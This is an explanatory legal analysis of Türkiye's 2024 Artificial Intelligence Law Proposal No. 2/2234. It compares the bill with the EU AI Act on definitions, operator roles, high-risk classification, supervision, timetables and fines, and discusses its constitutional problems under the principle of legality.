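# Türkiye's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Bill (No. 2/2234)

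## What the bill is and who submitted it

Türkiye's Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal (*Yapay Zeka Kanun Teklifi*), No. 2/2234, is an eight-article bill that would set general rules for developing, selling and using artificial intelligence. The Grand National Assembly of Türkiye (TBMM), the country's single-chamber parliament, received it on 24 June 2024 and has not enacted it. A March 2026 update to Werner's 2024 article, *Turkey Introduces Comprehensive AI Regulation Bill Aligned with EU Standards*, still lists it as a draft under review.

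The bill was the first of its kind in Türkiye. In *The First Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal in Türkiye*, published a week after the filing, the law firm Çakmak welcomed the bill as a first step but doubted that it could fully meet the country's need for AI legislation. The bill's brevity alone gives some reason for that doubt. It is about 500 words long in English, while the European Union's AI Act, the law it most resembles, has 113 articles and 13 annexes.

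### The eight articles

A full English text is available in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal (Turkish Parliament)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. In outline:

- **Article 1** sets the purpose (safe, ethical and fair use of AI, with protection for personal data and privacy) and the scope.
- **Article 2** defines artificial intelligence and the several kinds of "operator", the bill's collective word for providers, deployers, users, importers and distributors of AI systems.
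- **Article 3** lays down five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy.
- **Article 4** requires risk assessments, and for high-risk systems also registration and a conformity assessment, meaning a check that the system meets the legal requirements set for it.
- **Article 5** obliges operators to comply and gives "supervisory authorities" the power to monitor them.
- **Article 6** sets three levels of fine, the highest reaching 35 million lira or 7% of annual turnover.
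- **Article 7** brings the law into force on the day of its publication.
- **Article 8** makes the president responsible for executing it.

The last two of the bill's eight articles are standard closing provisions, so any changes it would make are in the first six. Turkish laws have commonly ended with a clause like Article 8 since 2018, when the president took over the old cabinet's executive powers, so the clause doesn't indicate that the text came from the presidency.

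AGORA's English text is the same unofficial translation that the Istanbul law firm Yazıcıoğlu Legal published in July 2024 as *English Translation Of The Law Proposal On AI*. Two English summaries that use the same phrase may both be based on this translation, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the Turkish original means. A lawyer whose argument depends on a single word should check the Turkish.

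### Who may propose a law in Türkiye

English-language descriptions of the bill often make it sound official. The international law firm CMS calls it a "long-awaited" Draft AI Law. *Draft Law on Regulations Regarding Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the Turkish firm Moroğlu Arseven, also uses "Draft Law". AGORA goes further and describes the document as "proposed by the government of Turkey". A reader used to British or EU lawmaking would assume that a ministry had written the text, consulted on it and secured majority support, and would expect it to pass eventually.

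Article 88 of Türkiye's constitution gives members of parliament the power to propose laws. Until 2018 the cabinet had this power too. A bill from the cabinet was called a *kanun tasarısı*, and a bill from one or more members a *kanun teklifi*. Constitutional amendments that voters approved in 2017 replaced the cabinet system with an executive presidency and abolished the *tasarı*. The president still submits the annual budget, but for an ordinary law the government has to find members willing to sign the bill.

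Every ordinary bill is therefore a *kanun teklifi*, so the label doesn't indicate who wrote the text. A ministry may have drafted it for members of the governing party to sign, or an opposition member may have written it alone to draw attention to a subject. The Yazıcıoğlu translation uses "law proposal", which is clumsy but is the literal rendering and the least misleading one. AGORA's "government of Turkey" is probably a standard label for any public body in the country, since the same entry also names the Grand National Assembly. It should not count as evidence that the government sponsored the bill.

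The difference matters in practice because most members' bills do not become law. Daily Sabah's *Parliament closes second legislative year, enacts 70 bills* reports that members proposed 796 bills in the legislative year that ended in summer 2024 and parliament enacted 70. Some of the 70 may have been proposed in an earlier year, so the figures do not give an exact success rate. They still show that filing a bill is easy and that a number in the 2/2000s is little indication of whether a bill will pass.

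### The sponsor

The name and party of the member who signed bill 2/2234 remain unconfirmed. Yazıcıoğlu Legal attributes the bill to "a member of parliament" and gives no name. The singular is only weak evidence of a single sponsor, because a translator might also use it for the first of several signatories.

The name of the bill's first signatory should appear in the list of incoming papers (*gelen kâğıtlar*) that the TBMM prints in the record of its sittings. Each entry for a bill also lists the number of co-signatories, the committees that will examine the bill and the date it arrived. In TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2024), the official record, the list for 26 June 2024 opens with bill 2/2237, so bill 2/2234 belongs in an earlier list, most likely that of 25 June.

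That record also shows how much the signatures can matter. It lists four new bills, 2/2237 to 2/2240, all under the heading "members' bills". Two have one signatory, one has four, and the other, a law on the teaching profession, has 101. On the same day the assembly was finishing a capital markets bill with 117 signatories, which it had moved to the top of its agenda at the request of the AK Party, President Erdoğan's party. A long list of names suggests, but does not prove, that a majority supports a bill, while a short one suggests that the sponsor is acting alone or for a small group. The number of signatures on the AI bill would therefore be nearly as informative as the sponsor's name.

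A bill's cover letter also shows the party of the deputy who submitted it. Türkkan (2026) used the letterhead of the opposition İYİ Party's parliamentary group for the cover letter to *Yapay Zekâ, Otomasyon ve Sosyal Dönüşüm Uyum Fonu Kurulması Hakkında Kanun Teklifi*, a separate bill to create a fund for adapting to AI and automation. The cover letter for 2/2234 would probably settle which party its submitter belonged to. It would be better evidence than a current list of members, which would show the new party of any deputy who has switched since June 2024. Without that letter, there is no good basis for calling the AI bill a ruling-party bill or an opposition one.

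Some indirect evidence suggests that the bill was not the government's chosen text. Ergül (2025), *Türkiye’nin Yapay Zeka Hukuku*, a study for the Ankara think tank SETA, reviewed Turkish developments eight months after the filing. The six headings in its chapter on Türkiye cover the national AI strategy, the strategy's steering board, parliament's research commission on AI, a planned commission at the Justice Ministry, the presidency's programme for 2025 and the judicial reform strategy, but not the bill. Throughout the study, Ergül describes an AI law as something Türkiye has yet to prepare, and urges ministries, companies, universities and civil society to contribute to it. This would be odd if the government already had a text before parliament. However, this is an inference from one author's choice of headings, and it leaves open whether the sponsor sat on the government benches.

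### The date

Yazıcıoğlu Legal gives 25 June 2024 as the date of submission, but nearly all other sources give 24 June, including Çakmak, CMS and Moroğlu Arseven. *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Law including artificial intelligence authority governance* (2024), from the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, also gives 24 June and records the bill's number as 2/2234. Several of these sources may have copied one another, so their agreement is weak evidence. Çakmak's date is more reliable than most because the firm linked directly to the TBMM's page for the bill.

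The date of submission is best given as 24 June. The 25 June date probably comes from the list of incoming papers. Bills 2/2237 and 2/2238 reached the speaker's office on 25 June, and the TBMM listed them on 26 June. With the same delay, a bill that arrived on Monday 24 June would appear in Tuesday's list, and a translator working from that list could easily mistake its date for the filing date. The delay is not a fixed rule, since two other bills arrived on 26 June and appeared in that day's list, but it accounts for both dates.

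### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a general law on artificial intelligence that applies across economic sectors and imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. It is usually described as having four risk levels. The first covers practices the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation that causes serious harm. The second covers high-risk systems, including many that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to judge creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and pass a conformity assessment before sale. The third carries only transparency duties; for example, a chatbot's users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth, minimal risk, covers everything else, such as spam filters, and carries almost no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose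 models, the large systems on which others build. The Act also applies to firms outside the EU that place AI systems on its market, so a Turkish exporter may have to comply whatever the TBMM decides.

The EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, about five weeks before the Turkish bill. As Ergül records, the EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August. Whoever drafted the Turkish bill could consult an agreed European law that nobody had yet had to apply.

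PYMNTS's *Turkiye’s Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal* (2024), a comparison of the two laws, describes the bill as inspired by the EU's AI Act, and the bill takes the terms "provider", "deployer", "high-risk" and "conformity assessment" from it. The bill leaves out the provisions that give those terms a definite meaning in the Act, above all the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. Türkiye is a candidate for EU membership but has no present duty to copy the Act, so borrowing only part of it was a choice.

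### Turkish policy and the law already in force

Turkish AI policy had been oriented towards Europe for some years. The Digital Transformation Office, then part of the presidency, produced the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for 2021–2025. CMS connects the bill with the strategy's aim of bringing Turkish rules into line with international standards, and adds that Türkiye often models its laws on those of the EU. This explains the bill's form well, but it doesn't show that the bill came out of the strategy, since any member of parliament can take up a goal the government has announced.

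The bill reached parliament before the 2024–2025 action plan took effect, which also counts against reading it as a planned step. The law firm Egemenoglu announced the plan's entry into force on 29 July 2024, five weeks after the bill had reached parliament, in *2024-2025 Action Plan For The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The sponsor may still have known what the plan would contain. A later note, Moroğlu Arseven's *Draft Law Proposing Amendments to Certain Laws Regarding Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different order, in which the strategy set the objectives, the action plan set out how to carry them out, and the bill followed "in this context".

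The bill's background also includes the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, adopted on 17 May 2024. The Council is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including Türkiye. Ergül notes that Türkiye took part in the negotiations. Like the EU Act, the convention calls for measures in proportion to risk, but its obligations fall on states, which choose their own legal means of meeting them. Türkiye could one day use an AI law for this purpose, whether or not that law grew out of this bill.

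Türkiye has no dedicated AI law, but existing laws already apply to AI. The most important is the Personal Data Protection Law (No. 6698) of 2016, which was modelled on an earlier EU data protection directive. Anyone who decides why and how to process personal data must have a legal ground for doing so, inform the people concerned and keep the data secure. People may object to an unfavourable result that comes solely from automated analysis of their data. The law does not mention AI, but Werner notes that it governs AI systems wherever they involve personal data, profiling or automated decisions about people. The Personal Data Protection Board, which enforces the law, has also issued recommendations on AI that draw on work by the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies.

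Law No. 6698 applies to an AI system only if the system processes personal data. It already applies to a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants. It may not apply to a system that steers heavy machinery by sensor readings, however much harm a failure could do, because such a system may handle no personal data. Bill 2/2234 would cover both systems.

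## Whom the bill would bind and what they would have to do

Turan Başara (2024) explains in *Avrupa Dijital Düzenleme Sisteminde Yapay Zekâ Yasası* that a lawyer applying the EU AI Act first asks whether the Act applies to a system and then which risk category the system falls into. Articles 1 to 5 of the Turkish bill follow roughly the same order, and a single case is enough to test them. Suppose a private hospital in Ankara buys software from a company abroad. The software examines chest scans and marks possible tumours, and a radiologist then makes the diagnosis.

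### Is the system AI?

Article 2 defines AI as computer-based systems that can perform "human-like cognitive functions", such as learning, reasoning, problem-solving, sensing and understanding language. The EU Act defines AI systems as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Çakmak points out that the Turkish definition includes neither autonomy nor inference.

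The difference matters mainly for borderline software. A payroll program that calculates tax using an accountant's rules solves a problem that people used to solve by reasoning, so it arguably meets the Turkish test. It would normally fall outside the EU Act, whose recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that has learned to predict turbine failures from vibration data is AI under the EU test, but its maker could argue that it fails the Turkish test because nothing about it is human-like.

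The EU definition isn't easy to apply either, and the European Commission had to publish guidelines on it in February 2025. But it depends on how the software works, which an engineer can usually determine from the design. Applying the term "human-like" requires comparing the software with the mind, and two experts could reasonably disagree about that comparison.

The hospital's software passes both tests because it learned from earlier scans and does part of what a radiologist does when looking at an image.

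### Who is an operator?

Both laws divide the people who make, sell and use AI into roles. The names are nearly the same, but the definitions are not:

| Role | The bill | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops, produces and markets AI systems | Develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name |
| Deployer | Distributes systems commercially or uses them in its own operations ("deployer/user") | Uses a system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity |
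| Importer | Imports systems from abroad | Is based in the EU and places on its market a system that carries a foreign company's name |
| Distributor | Markets and sells systems | Makes a system available on the EU market without being its provider or importer |

Under the bill, a hospital that uses AI software in its own operations is a deployer/user. If it buys the software directly from a foreign company, it is also an importer. Under the EU AI Act, the same hospital would normally be only a deployer, because it doesn't place the software on the market.

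The merged role of "deployer/user" is odd because it covers both wholesalers and hospitals, and a wholesaler is presumably also a distributor. This may be partly a translation problem, since the English text in AGORA has "distribute" where Çakmak has "deploys", and CMS calls the role "supplier/user". If "deploys" is right, most of the overlap with distributors disappears. Either way, the overlap has little practical effect, because Articles 4 to 6 impose the same duties on all operators.

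The foreign company fits the definition of a provider, but the bill has no clause on territorial reach. The EU Act covers foreign companies that sell systems in the EU, and also providers and deployers abroad if a system's output is used there, as Ozdirekcan Dundar Senocak Ak's *The Regulatory Landscape Of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's note for businesses, points out. The EU Act also requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU. Without such a rule, a Turkish regulator with a complaint about the tumour software might find that it could easily reach only the hospital.

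Çakmak also objects that the definitions refer only to "natural or legal persons", whereas the EU Act adds public authorities and agencies. Çakmak concludes that the bill leaves out the public sector's development and use of AI, and Ozdirekcan Dundar Senocak Ak reads it the same way. This probably goes too far. Municipalities, state universities and the state itself are legal persons in Turkish law, so a court could hold that the definitions already include them. Still, it would be better for a law meant to bind the state to name it. Excluding public bodies would leave a large gap, since they use AI in areas including the judiciary, municipalities, public security, education, health and taxation (Çağlayan Aksoy 2025, *The Law of the Algorithmic State*).

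The other objection is that the bill, unlike the EU Act, does not exempt people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Çakmak finds it unclear whether "their own operations" includes private activities. If it does, a student who asks a chatbot to check an essay would be an operator and would have to comply with the whole law. The word "operations" suggests a business or an institution, and a court would probably read it that way, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding a phrase.

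The bill also lacks the EU Act's other exemptions. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, includes an exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. A university laboratory that tests an experimental model would not have this exemption under the bill.

Article 1 also extends the law to "persons affected" by AI systems, who in the hospital's case are the patients. They do not count as operators, and no later article gives them a right or a duty. A patient whose tumour the software missed could not use the bill to demand an explanation or file a complaint. The EU Act lets anyone complain to a supervisory authority about a suspected breach, and it gives a right to an explanation of decisions involving some high-risk systems.

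### Is the system high-risk?

Article 4 requires registration and conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, but the bill does not define "high-risk", set criteria for it or list the systems it covers. Çakmak, CMS, Ozdirekcan Dundar Senocak Ak and Çağlayan Aksoy all make this criticism. It is the most serious one, because the bill's only specific duties depend on the term.

Under Article 6 of the EU Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies to a system that is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second applies to a system with a use listed in Annex III, which covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. A provider can avoid the Annex III classification by showing that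 the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

The bill's articles do not mention autonomous vehicles, medical diagnostic systems or AI used in the justice system. Çağlayan Aksoy places all three in the rationale (*gerekçe*), the explanatory text filed with the bill, where they are examples. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Law including business registration requirement* says the law would classify them as high-risk, which gives the impression that the bill itself contains a list.

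If the bill passed, only its articles would become law and appear in the Official Gazette, not its rationale. A Turkish court may consult a rationale to find out what an unclear article was meant to achieve, but it cannot enforce the rationale as a rule. The closest EU equivalent is a recital, one of the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, explains that recitals do not bind on their own, but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. Because recitals are part of the published law, a Turkish rationale probably carries somewhat less weight.

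The examples would help the hospital, since a court consulting them would very likely treat tumour-detection software as high-risk. They would be of little use to a bank that scores loan applicants or an employer that sorts CVs. Both uses are on the EU's list, but neither resembles a self-driving car closely enough to be sure that a court would treat it as high-risk. The example of the courts also bears on Çakmak's point about public authorities. It suggests that the law was expected to reach at least some AI used by public bodies, although it could do so through the private companies that supply the courts.

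The hospital's software is high-risk under the EU's AI Act because of how it is regulated as a medical device. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most AI-based diagnostic software needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, and that this automatically makes it high-risk. The European Parliament had wanted to leave such devices mainly to medical device law, but the May 2026 compromise kept them under both that law and the AI Act. This may change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework.

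The EU test can also distinguish between functions of the same product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A feature that only makes a scanner quicker or more convenient to use doesn't normally make the scanner high-risk. The Turkish bill offers no way to decide whether the hospital's appointment-booking software belongs in the same risk category as its diagnostic software.

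### What would operators have to do?

Every operator would have to follow the five principles in Article 3. AI systems would have to operate safely without harming users, and clear information about how they function would have to be available. They would also have to produce fair outcomes and not discriminate. The people responsible for the outcomes would have to be identified and held to account, and operators would have to protect personal data and privacy. Article 4 would also require a risk assessment during development and use, and "special measures" for high-risk systems.

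These duties apply to all AI, however harmless. A company with a spam filter would have to assess the filter's risks and explain how it works, whereas the same company would have almost no duties under the EU's AI Act. At least on paper, the bill is stricter than the Act on low-risk systems, but it is much less specific about dangerous ones.

The bill also doesn't specify who must perform most of the duties. Article 4, for example, requires risk assessments but doesn't assign them to anyone. Digital Policy Alert treats them as a task for developers, which is sensible but is not in the article. Because Article 5 obliges all operators to comply with the whole law, the foreign company, a Turkish distributor and the hospital could each have to carry out a full assessment of the same software. Each could instead assume that another had done it.

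The EU Act divides the work by role, and Karadeniz, in *Avrupa Birliği Yapay Zekâ Kanunu’nun Risk Grupları ve İlgililerin Yükümlülükleri Bağlamında İncelenmesi*, analyses it in terms of both risk groups and the obligations of each party. For high-risk systems most of the burden falls on the provider:

- **Data:** the provider must train and test the system on relevant and sufficiently representative data.
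- **Documentation:** it must write technical documentation that lets an authority check compliance, and instructions that a deployer can follow.
- **Logging:** the system must record events automatically, so that investigators can trace what happened.
- **Human oversight:** the design must let a person understand the system's limits and override it.
- **Performance:** the system must be accurate, robust and secure against attack, and the provider must go on monitoring it after sale.

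Importers and distributors mainly check that the provider has done this. A deployer such as the hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months.

The bill has no counterpart to most of these rules. CMS notes that it does not require human oversight. For the hospital, that duty is perhaps the most important, since a radiologist under time pressure may accept whatever the software marks. "Safety" might be broad enough to require oversight, but a hospital manager would not learn from Article 3 that the radiologist needs the authority and time to disagree with the software.

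The principles can also conflict. To find out whether the software misses more tumours in one ethnic group than in another, the hospital would have to analyse patients' ethnicity together with their health records, and Turkish data protection law gives both kinds of data special protection. Fairness seems to require the analysis, while privacy counts against it, and the bill has no rule for choosing between them. By contrast, the EU's July amendment lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, if other data (including synthetic data) would not suffice, and if they restrict access and delete the data afterwards.

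Registration and conformity assessment are more concrete, so Çağlayan Aksoy slightly overstates in writing that the bill introduces no specific obligations for high-risk systems. Both still raise practical questions. If twenty hospitals use the same software, Article 4 does not make clear whether it should be registered once or twenty times. In the EU, the provider normally registers a system, and only if it is high-risk under Annex III, so the tumour software would not need an entry in the AI Act's database.

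In the EU, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, but a notified body examines most diagnostic software. Türkiye already applies medical device rules modelled on the EU's, so diagnostic software should have a certificate before it reaches a hospital. The bill does not provide for an authority to accept that certificate, or for a second assessment if the authority refuses it.

### Who would supervise them?

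Articles 4 and 5 leave registration and monitoring to "supervisory authorities", but no article identifies them. English summaries tend not to make this clear. Digital Policy Alert, for example, refers to "designated supervisory authorities". Moroğlu Arseven says the authorities could carry out conformity assessments, request documents and impose sanctions, but the translated Article 5 mentions only "the necessary powers", so the list probably comes from the bill's rationale.

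The plural suggests that the drafter had existing regulators in mind, each acting in its own field. Çağlayan Aksoy names several that already deal with AI indirectly, including the data protection, telecommunications, banking, capital markets and competition authorities. This could work for a bank, but the health ministry, the medical devices agency and the data protection authority could each plausibly claim responsibility for the hospital's software. When the law took effect, a hospital manager would not know which of them to register it with.

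Article 8 makes the president responsible for executing the law, and the president could probably fill part of the gap, because the constitution allows presidential decrees to set the duties of ministries. Baydemir (2024), in *Türk İdari Teşkilatında Yapay Zeka Alanında Düzenleyici ve Denetleyici Kurum İhtiyacı*, argues that Türkiye needs an AI law because the administration may act only under rules already laid down in law, and that this law should also provide for the authority. Baydemir would prefer a specialised regulator, arguing that existing bodies lack the expertise to supervise AI. Whether Türkiye needs a new institution is debatable, but the argument for naming some authority is hard to rebut, and the power to fine also depends on naming one.

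### Models, transition and the EU timetable

The bill also has no counterpart to the EU Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. The EU Act requires the makers of these models to give technical information to companies that build on them. The bill's definition of AI is wide enough to include the models, but the bill places no such duty on their makers. If a Turkish firm built a symptom-checking chatbot on a foreign model, the bill would make the firm answerable for safety and fairness but would give it no right to the information it needed.

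Article 7 would bring every duty into force on the day of publication, including for systems already in use. The EU chose a staggered timetable and has since had to extend it. The amending regulation explains why: technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and keeping to the original date would have raised costs without good reason. Turkish commentary from 2024, including the note by Ozdirekcan Dundar Senocak Ak, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's main date. That is still the general date, but it no longer holds for high-risk systems. The current dates come from the amending regulation and from the consolidated article in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*:

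| Date | EU rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices and staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models, governance and most penalty provisions |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, apart from the rules with later dates |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that creates sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
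| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products, such as diagnostic software |

The EU Act also spares older systems. If a provider lawfully sold the first unit of a high-risk model in the EU before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital in Munich could therefore spend years using tumour software first sold in 2027 without the Act's high-risk rules applying to it, while the hospital in Ankara would have to comply from the day the Turkish bill took effect.

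### Can later rules supply the detail?

The bill's defenders accept that it lacks detail. CMS expects secondary legislation (regulations the executive makes under a law) to define high-risk systems and the responsibilities of each role, probably in line with the EU Act. Ozdirekcan Dundar Senocak Ak expects the criteria to be set either this way or by amendment. Çağlayan Aksoy also thinks secondary rules may clear up some of the uncertainty, and Türkiye's regulation of crypto assets is a precedent.

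This defence is reasonable in principle, because AI changes quickly and a regulator can revise a list more easily than parliament can amend a law. The EU Act also leaves much to standards, guidelines and later Commission decisions. A short law might be easier for parliament to pass, too.

A law that leaves much of its detail for later needs a body with the power to write the rules. The capital markets bill on crypto, which the assembly was completing in the week the AI bill arrived, also left much of its detail for later, but it put an existing regulator, the Capital Markets Board, in charge of licensing crypto firms and writing the rules. The Board issued detailed rules in March 2025. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2016 created a board with the power to make rules, and gave organisations two years to bring the data they already held into line with the law.

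Bill 2/2234 does not instruct anyone to write secondary legislation. Its articles mention such legislation only in Article 5, which obliges operators to comply with "related regulations". Ministries have a general constitutional power to make regulations for applying laws in their own fields, so they could act without an instruction, but they would have no duty or deadline to do so. Several ministries might also define "high-risk" differently, or each might wait for the others.

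A committee could fix much of this by naming an authority, requiring it to publish a list of high-risk systems within a year, and postponing registration and conformity assessment until the list is out. It could add a sentence saying how the bill applies to public bodies and private users. The bill would still be only a page or two long, and the hospital would know whether, where and by when to register its software.

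## What the fines are and whether they could be imposed

The bill leaves out most of the EU AI Act's detail, but its Article 6 sets fines at nearly the same figures as the Act, in lira instead of euros. The EU column below follows Article 99 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII Penalties* reproduces with the 2026 amendments marked.

| Breach | Maximum under the bill | Maximum under the EU AI Act |
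|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI | 35 million lira or 7% of annual turnover | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breach of obligations | 15 million lira or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| False information | 7.5 million lira or 1.5% | €7.5 million or 1% |

### The 1.5% figure

Only the last percentage differs, probably because the drafter took the numbers from an announcement of the political deal that EU negotiators reached on the Act in December 2023. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gave the lowest level of fine as €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover. The Council of the EU's release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), also gave 1.5%, and it listed all three levels in the same order as the bill. The text that the Parliament adopted in March 2024 has 1%.

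The most likely explanation is that the drafter worked from a summary of the December deal, perhaps a press release, a news report or a law firm's note, and not from the final Act, although the final text was available by June 2024. This is an inference, and the drafter may have chosen 1.5% deliberately, though it is hard to see why anyone would raise that one figure and leave the other five unchanged. The bill's phrase "prohibited applications" is not evidence for either explanation, because the Turkish word *uygulama* can mean both "application", the term in the press releases, and "practice", the term in the Act.

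### The higher figure or the lower?

At all three levels, the fixed sum and the percentage are equal for a company with a turnover of 500 million lira: 7% of that is 35 million, 3% is 15 million and 1.5% is 7.5 million. For any other company the two figures differ, and Article 6 joins them only with "or". The maximum fine for prohibited AI would then be:

| Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum if the higher figure applies | Maximum if the lower figure applies |
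|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million lira | 7 million | 35 million | 7 million |
| 500 million lira | 35 million | 35 million | 35 million |
| 2 billion lira | 140 million | 140 million | 35 million |

For the smallest of these companies, the higher figure is 35% of a year's turnover, which could put them out of business. For a very large company, the lower figure would be trivial, at no more than 35 million lira per breach. The drafter copied the EU Act's numbers but not its rules for choosing between them. The Act applies the higher figure in general and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. Since July 2026 it has also applied the lower one to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

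The bill also doesn't specify which turnover counts. *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's tracker of AI regulation, takes it to be global turnover in the preceding financial year, as in the EU, but the translated article has only "annual turnover". If a foreign software company had sales of 200 million lira in Türkiye and 100 billion worldwide, a 7 per cent fine would be 14 million lira based on Turkish turnover and 7 billion based on global turnover. Türkiye's competition law, which also ties fines to turnover, at least specifies the year.

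English summaries disagree about the fixed sums as well. CMS treats 35 million lira as a set amount and only the 7% as a maximum, whereas AGORA puts "up to" before both. AGORA's version is closer to the EU model and more plausible, since a set amount would not let a regulator fine a trivial breach less than a grave one.

A ministry could not settle these questions later by regulation, because Article 4 of the Misdemeanours Law (No. 5326) of 2005, the general law on administrative fines, allows only a law to determine the type, duration and amount of a sanction (full text in the bar association's copy, Türkiye Barolar Birliği, *Kabahatler Kanunu*). If the TBMM passed the bill's Article 6 as it stands, the courts would have to choose between the readings. A regulator would argue that "or" leaves the choice to the authority, which in effect means the higher figure. The company would reply that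 a penalty this uncertain can't exceed the lower one.

### What the lira sums are worth

Yazıcıoğlu Legal converted 35 million lira to €996,616 at the exchange rate of 28 June 2024. *27 Kasım 2026 Euro Bugün Kaç TL?* (Türkmen, 2026) gives a rate of about 55.8 lira to the euro for 27 November 2026, which makes the same sum worth about €627,000, or 37% less. The EU's fixed maximum fine for prohibited practices is now about 56 times as large.

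Because the bill copies the EU's numbers without converting them to lira, the percentages also affect much smaller companies. In the EU, 7% of turnover exceeds the fixed sum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Under the bill, it does so above 500 million lira, or about €9 million, a threshold that many mid-sized Turkish firms exceed. If the higher figure applies, the percentage would be the real maximum for most sizeable companies, and the weakness of the lira would matter much less than it first appears.

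Turkish law would adjust the bill's fixed fines for inflation, but only after enactment. Article 17 of the Misdemeanours Law raises administrative fines every January by the official revaluation rate, which is based on producer prices. The rate for 2027 is 27.83%, and 12punto's *Yeniden değerleme oranı belli oldu* (2026) confirms that it applies to administrative fines. The increase takes effect on 1 January unless the president lowers it, according to Son Dakika's *Yeniden değerleme oranı belli oldu! İşte kalem kalem 2027'nin zamlı tarifesi* (2026). If the bill had become law during 2026, the top fine would rise to about 44.7 million lira in January 2027. If it had become law during 2025, the top fine would reach about 56.1 million lira by then, because it would also have risen by the previous year's rate of 25.49%, reported in Haber7's *Vergi, harç ve cezalarda yeni dönem* (2026).

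The fines in a bill don't get the yearly increase while it waits in parliament. If the TBMM passed the text unchanged in 2027, indexation would start from the 35 million lira proposed in June 2024, and the value lost to inflation since then would not be restored. Proportional fines are exempt from the yearly increase, but they tend to rise with prices anyway because turnover in lira does.

### A fine for breaking a ban that does not exist

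The largest fine is for "prohibited artificial intelligence applications", but no article of the bill prohibits any. White & Case notes that the bill leaves open when AI can be prohibited, on what basis and by whom. In the EU Act, the corresponding fine is for breaching Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices. They include scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, inferring employees' emotions at work, and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The European Parliament's 2023 press release listed most of these bans, so the bill's drafter could have copied them from there.

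If "prohibited" meant "contrary to the principles in Article 3", the same conduct would fall under two levels of fine, and the bill doesn't specify which one a regulator should apply. An AI system that discriminates, for example, would be a prohibited application, but it would also breach an obligation, because the principles are obligations too, and that breach carries the 15 million lira fine. Reading the word as a reference to bans in other Turkish laws doesn't help much either, because Article 6 doesn't indicate which laws.

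### The principle of legality

Under the principle of legality in Article 38 of the constitution, the state may punish people only for acts that were already punishable by law, and only a law may set the penalty. Çakmak objected to the bill on this ground a week after it was filed, arguing that it would first have to set out the prohibited practices and the operators' obligations in detail.

The level of detail required by the constitution depends partly on the kind of fine. A criminal court imposes a judicial fine for a crime, while an authority imposes an administrative fine for a misdemeanour (*kabahat*), a less serious wrong. The translated Article 6 uses only the word "fine", without specifying which kind. The supervisory authorities in Article 5 and the European model both suggest administrative fines, a reading that is also more favourable to the bill. Çadak (2024), in *Suçta ve Cezada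 Kanunilik İlkesi Bağlamında İki Güncel Sorun*, explains that Turkish law is strict about who may define a crime but has relaxed the rule for misdemeanours. Under Article 4 of the Misdemeanours Law, parliament may set a framework for the scope and conditions of a misdemeanour, and the administration may fill in the content by regulation.

Türkiye's Constitutional Court, the Anayasa Mahkemesi (2024), examined this arrangement in a decision published in the Official Gazette on 14 June 2024, ten days before the bill was submitted. The case concerned Law No. 1705, a 1930 law against the adulteration of goods, which allowed fines of 500 to 20,000 lira for breaking the ministry's decisions and regulations. A judge in Bolu hearing a challenge to one of these fines asked the Court to annul both that provision and the part of Article 4 that allows regulations to fill in a framework.

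The Court upheld Article 4. It reasoned that parliament works slowly while economic and technical conditions change fast, so the legality principle can apply more flexibly to administrative offences than to crimes. But people must still be able to foresee from the law itself which conduct will bring which penalty. The Court unanimously annulled the fine in Law No. 1705 because neither that law nor any other set the scope and conditions of the rules the ministry could make, so parliament had in effect left the ministry to decide what was punishable.

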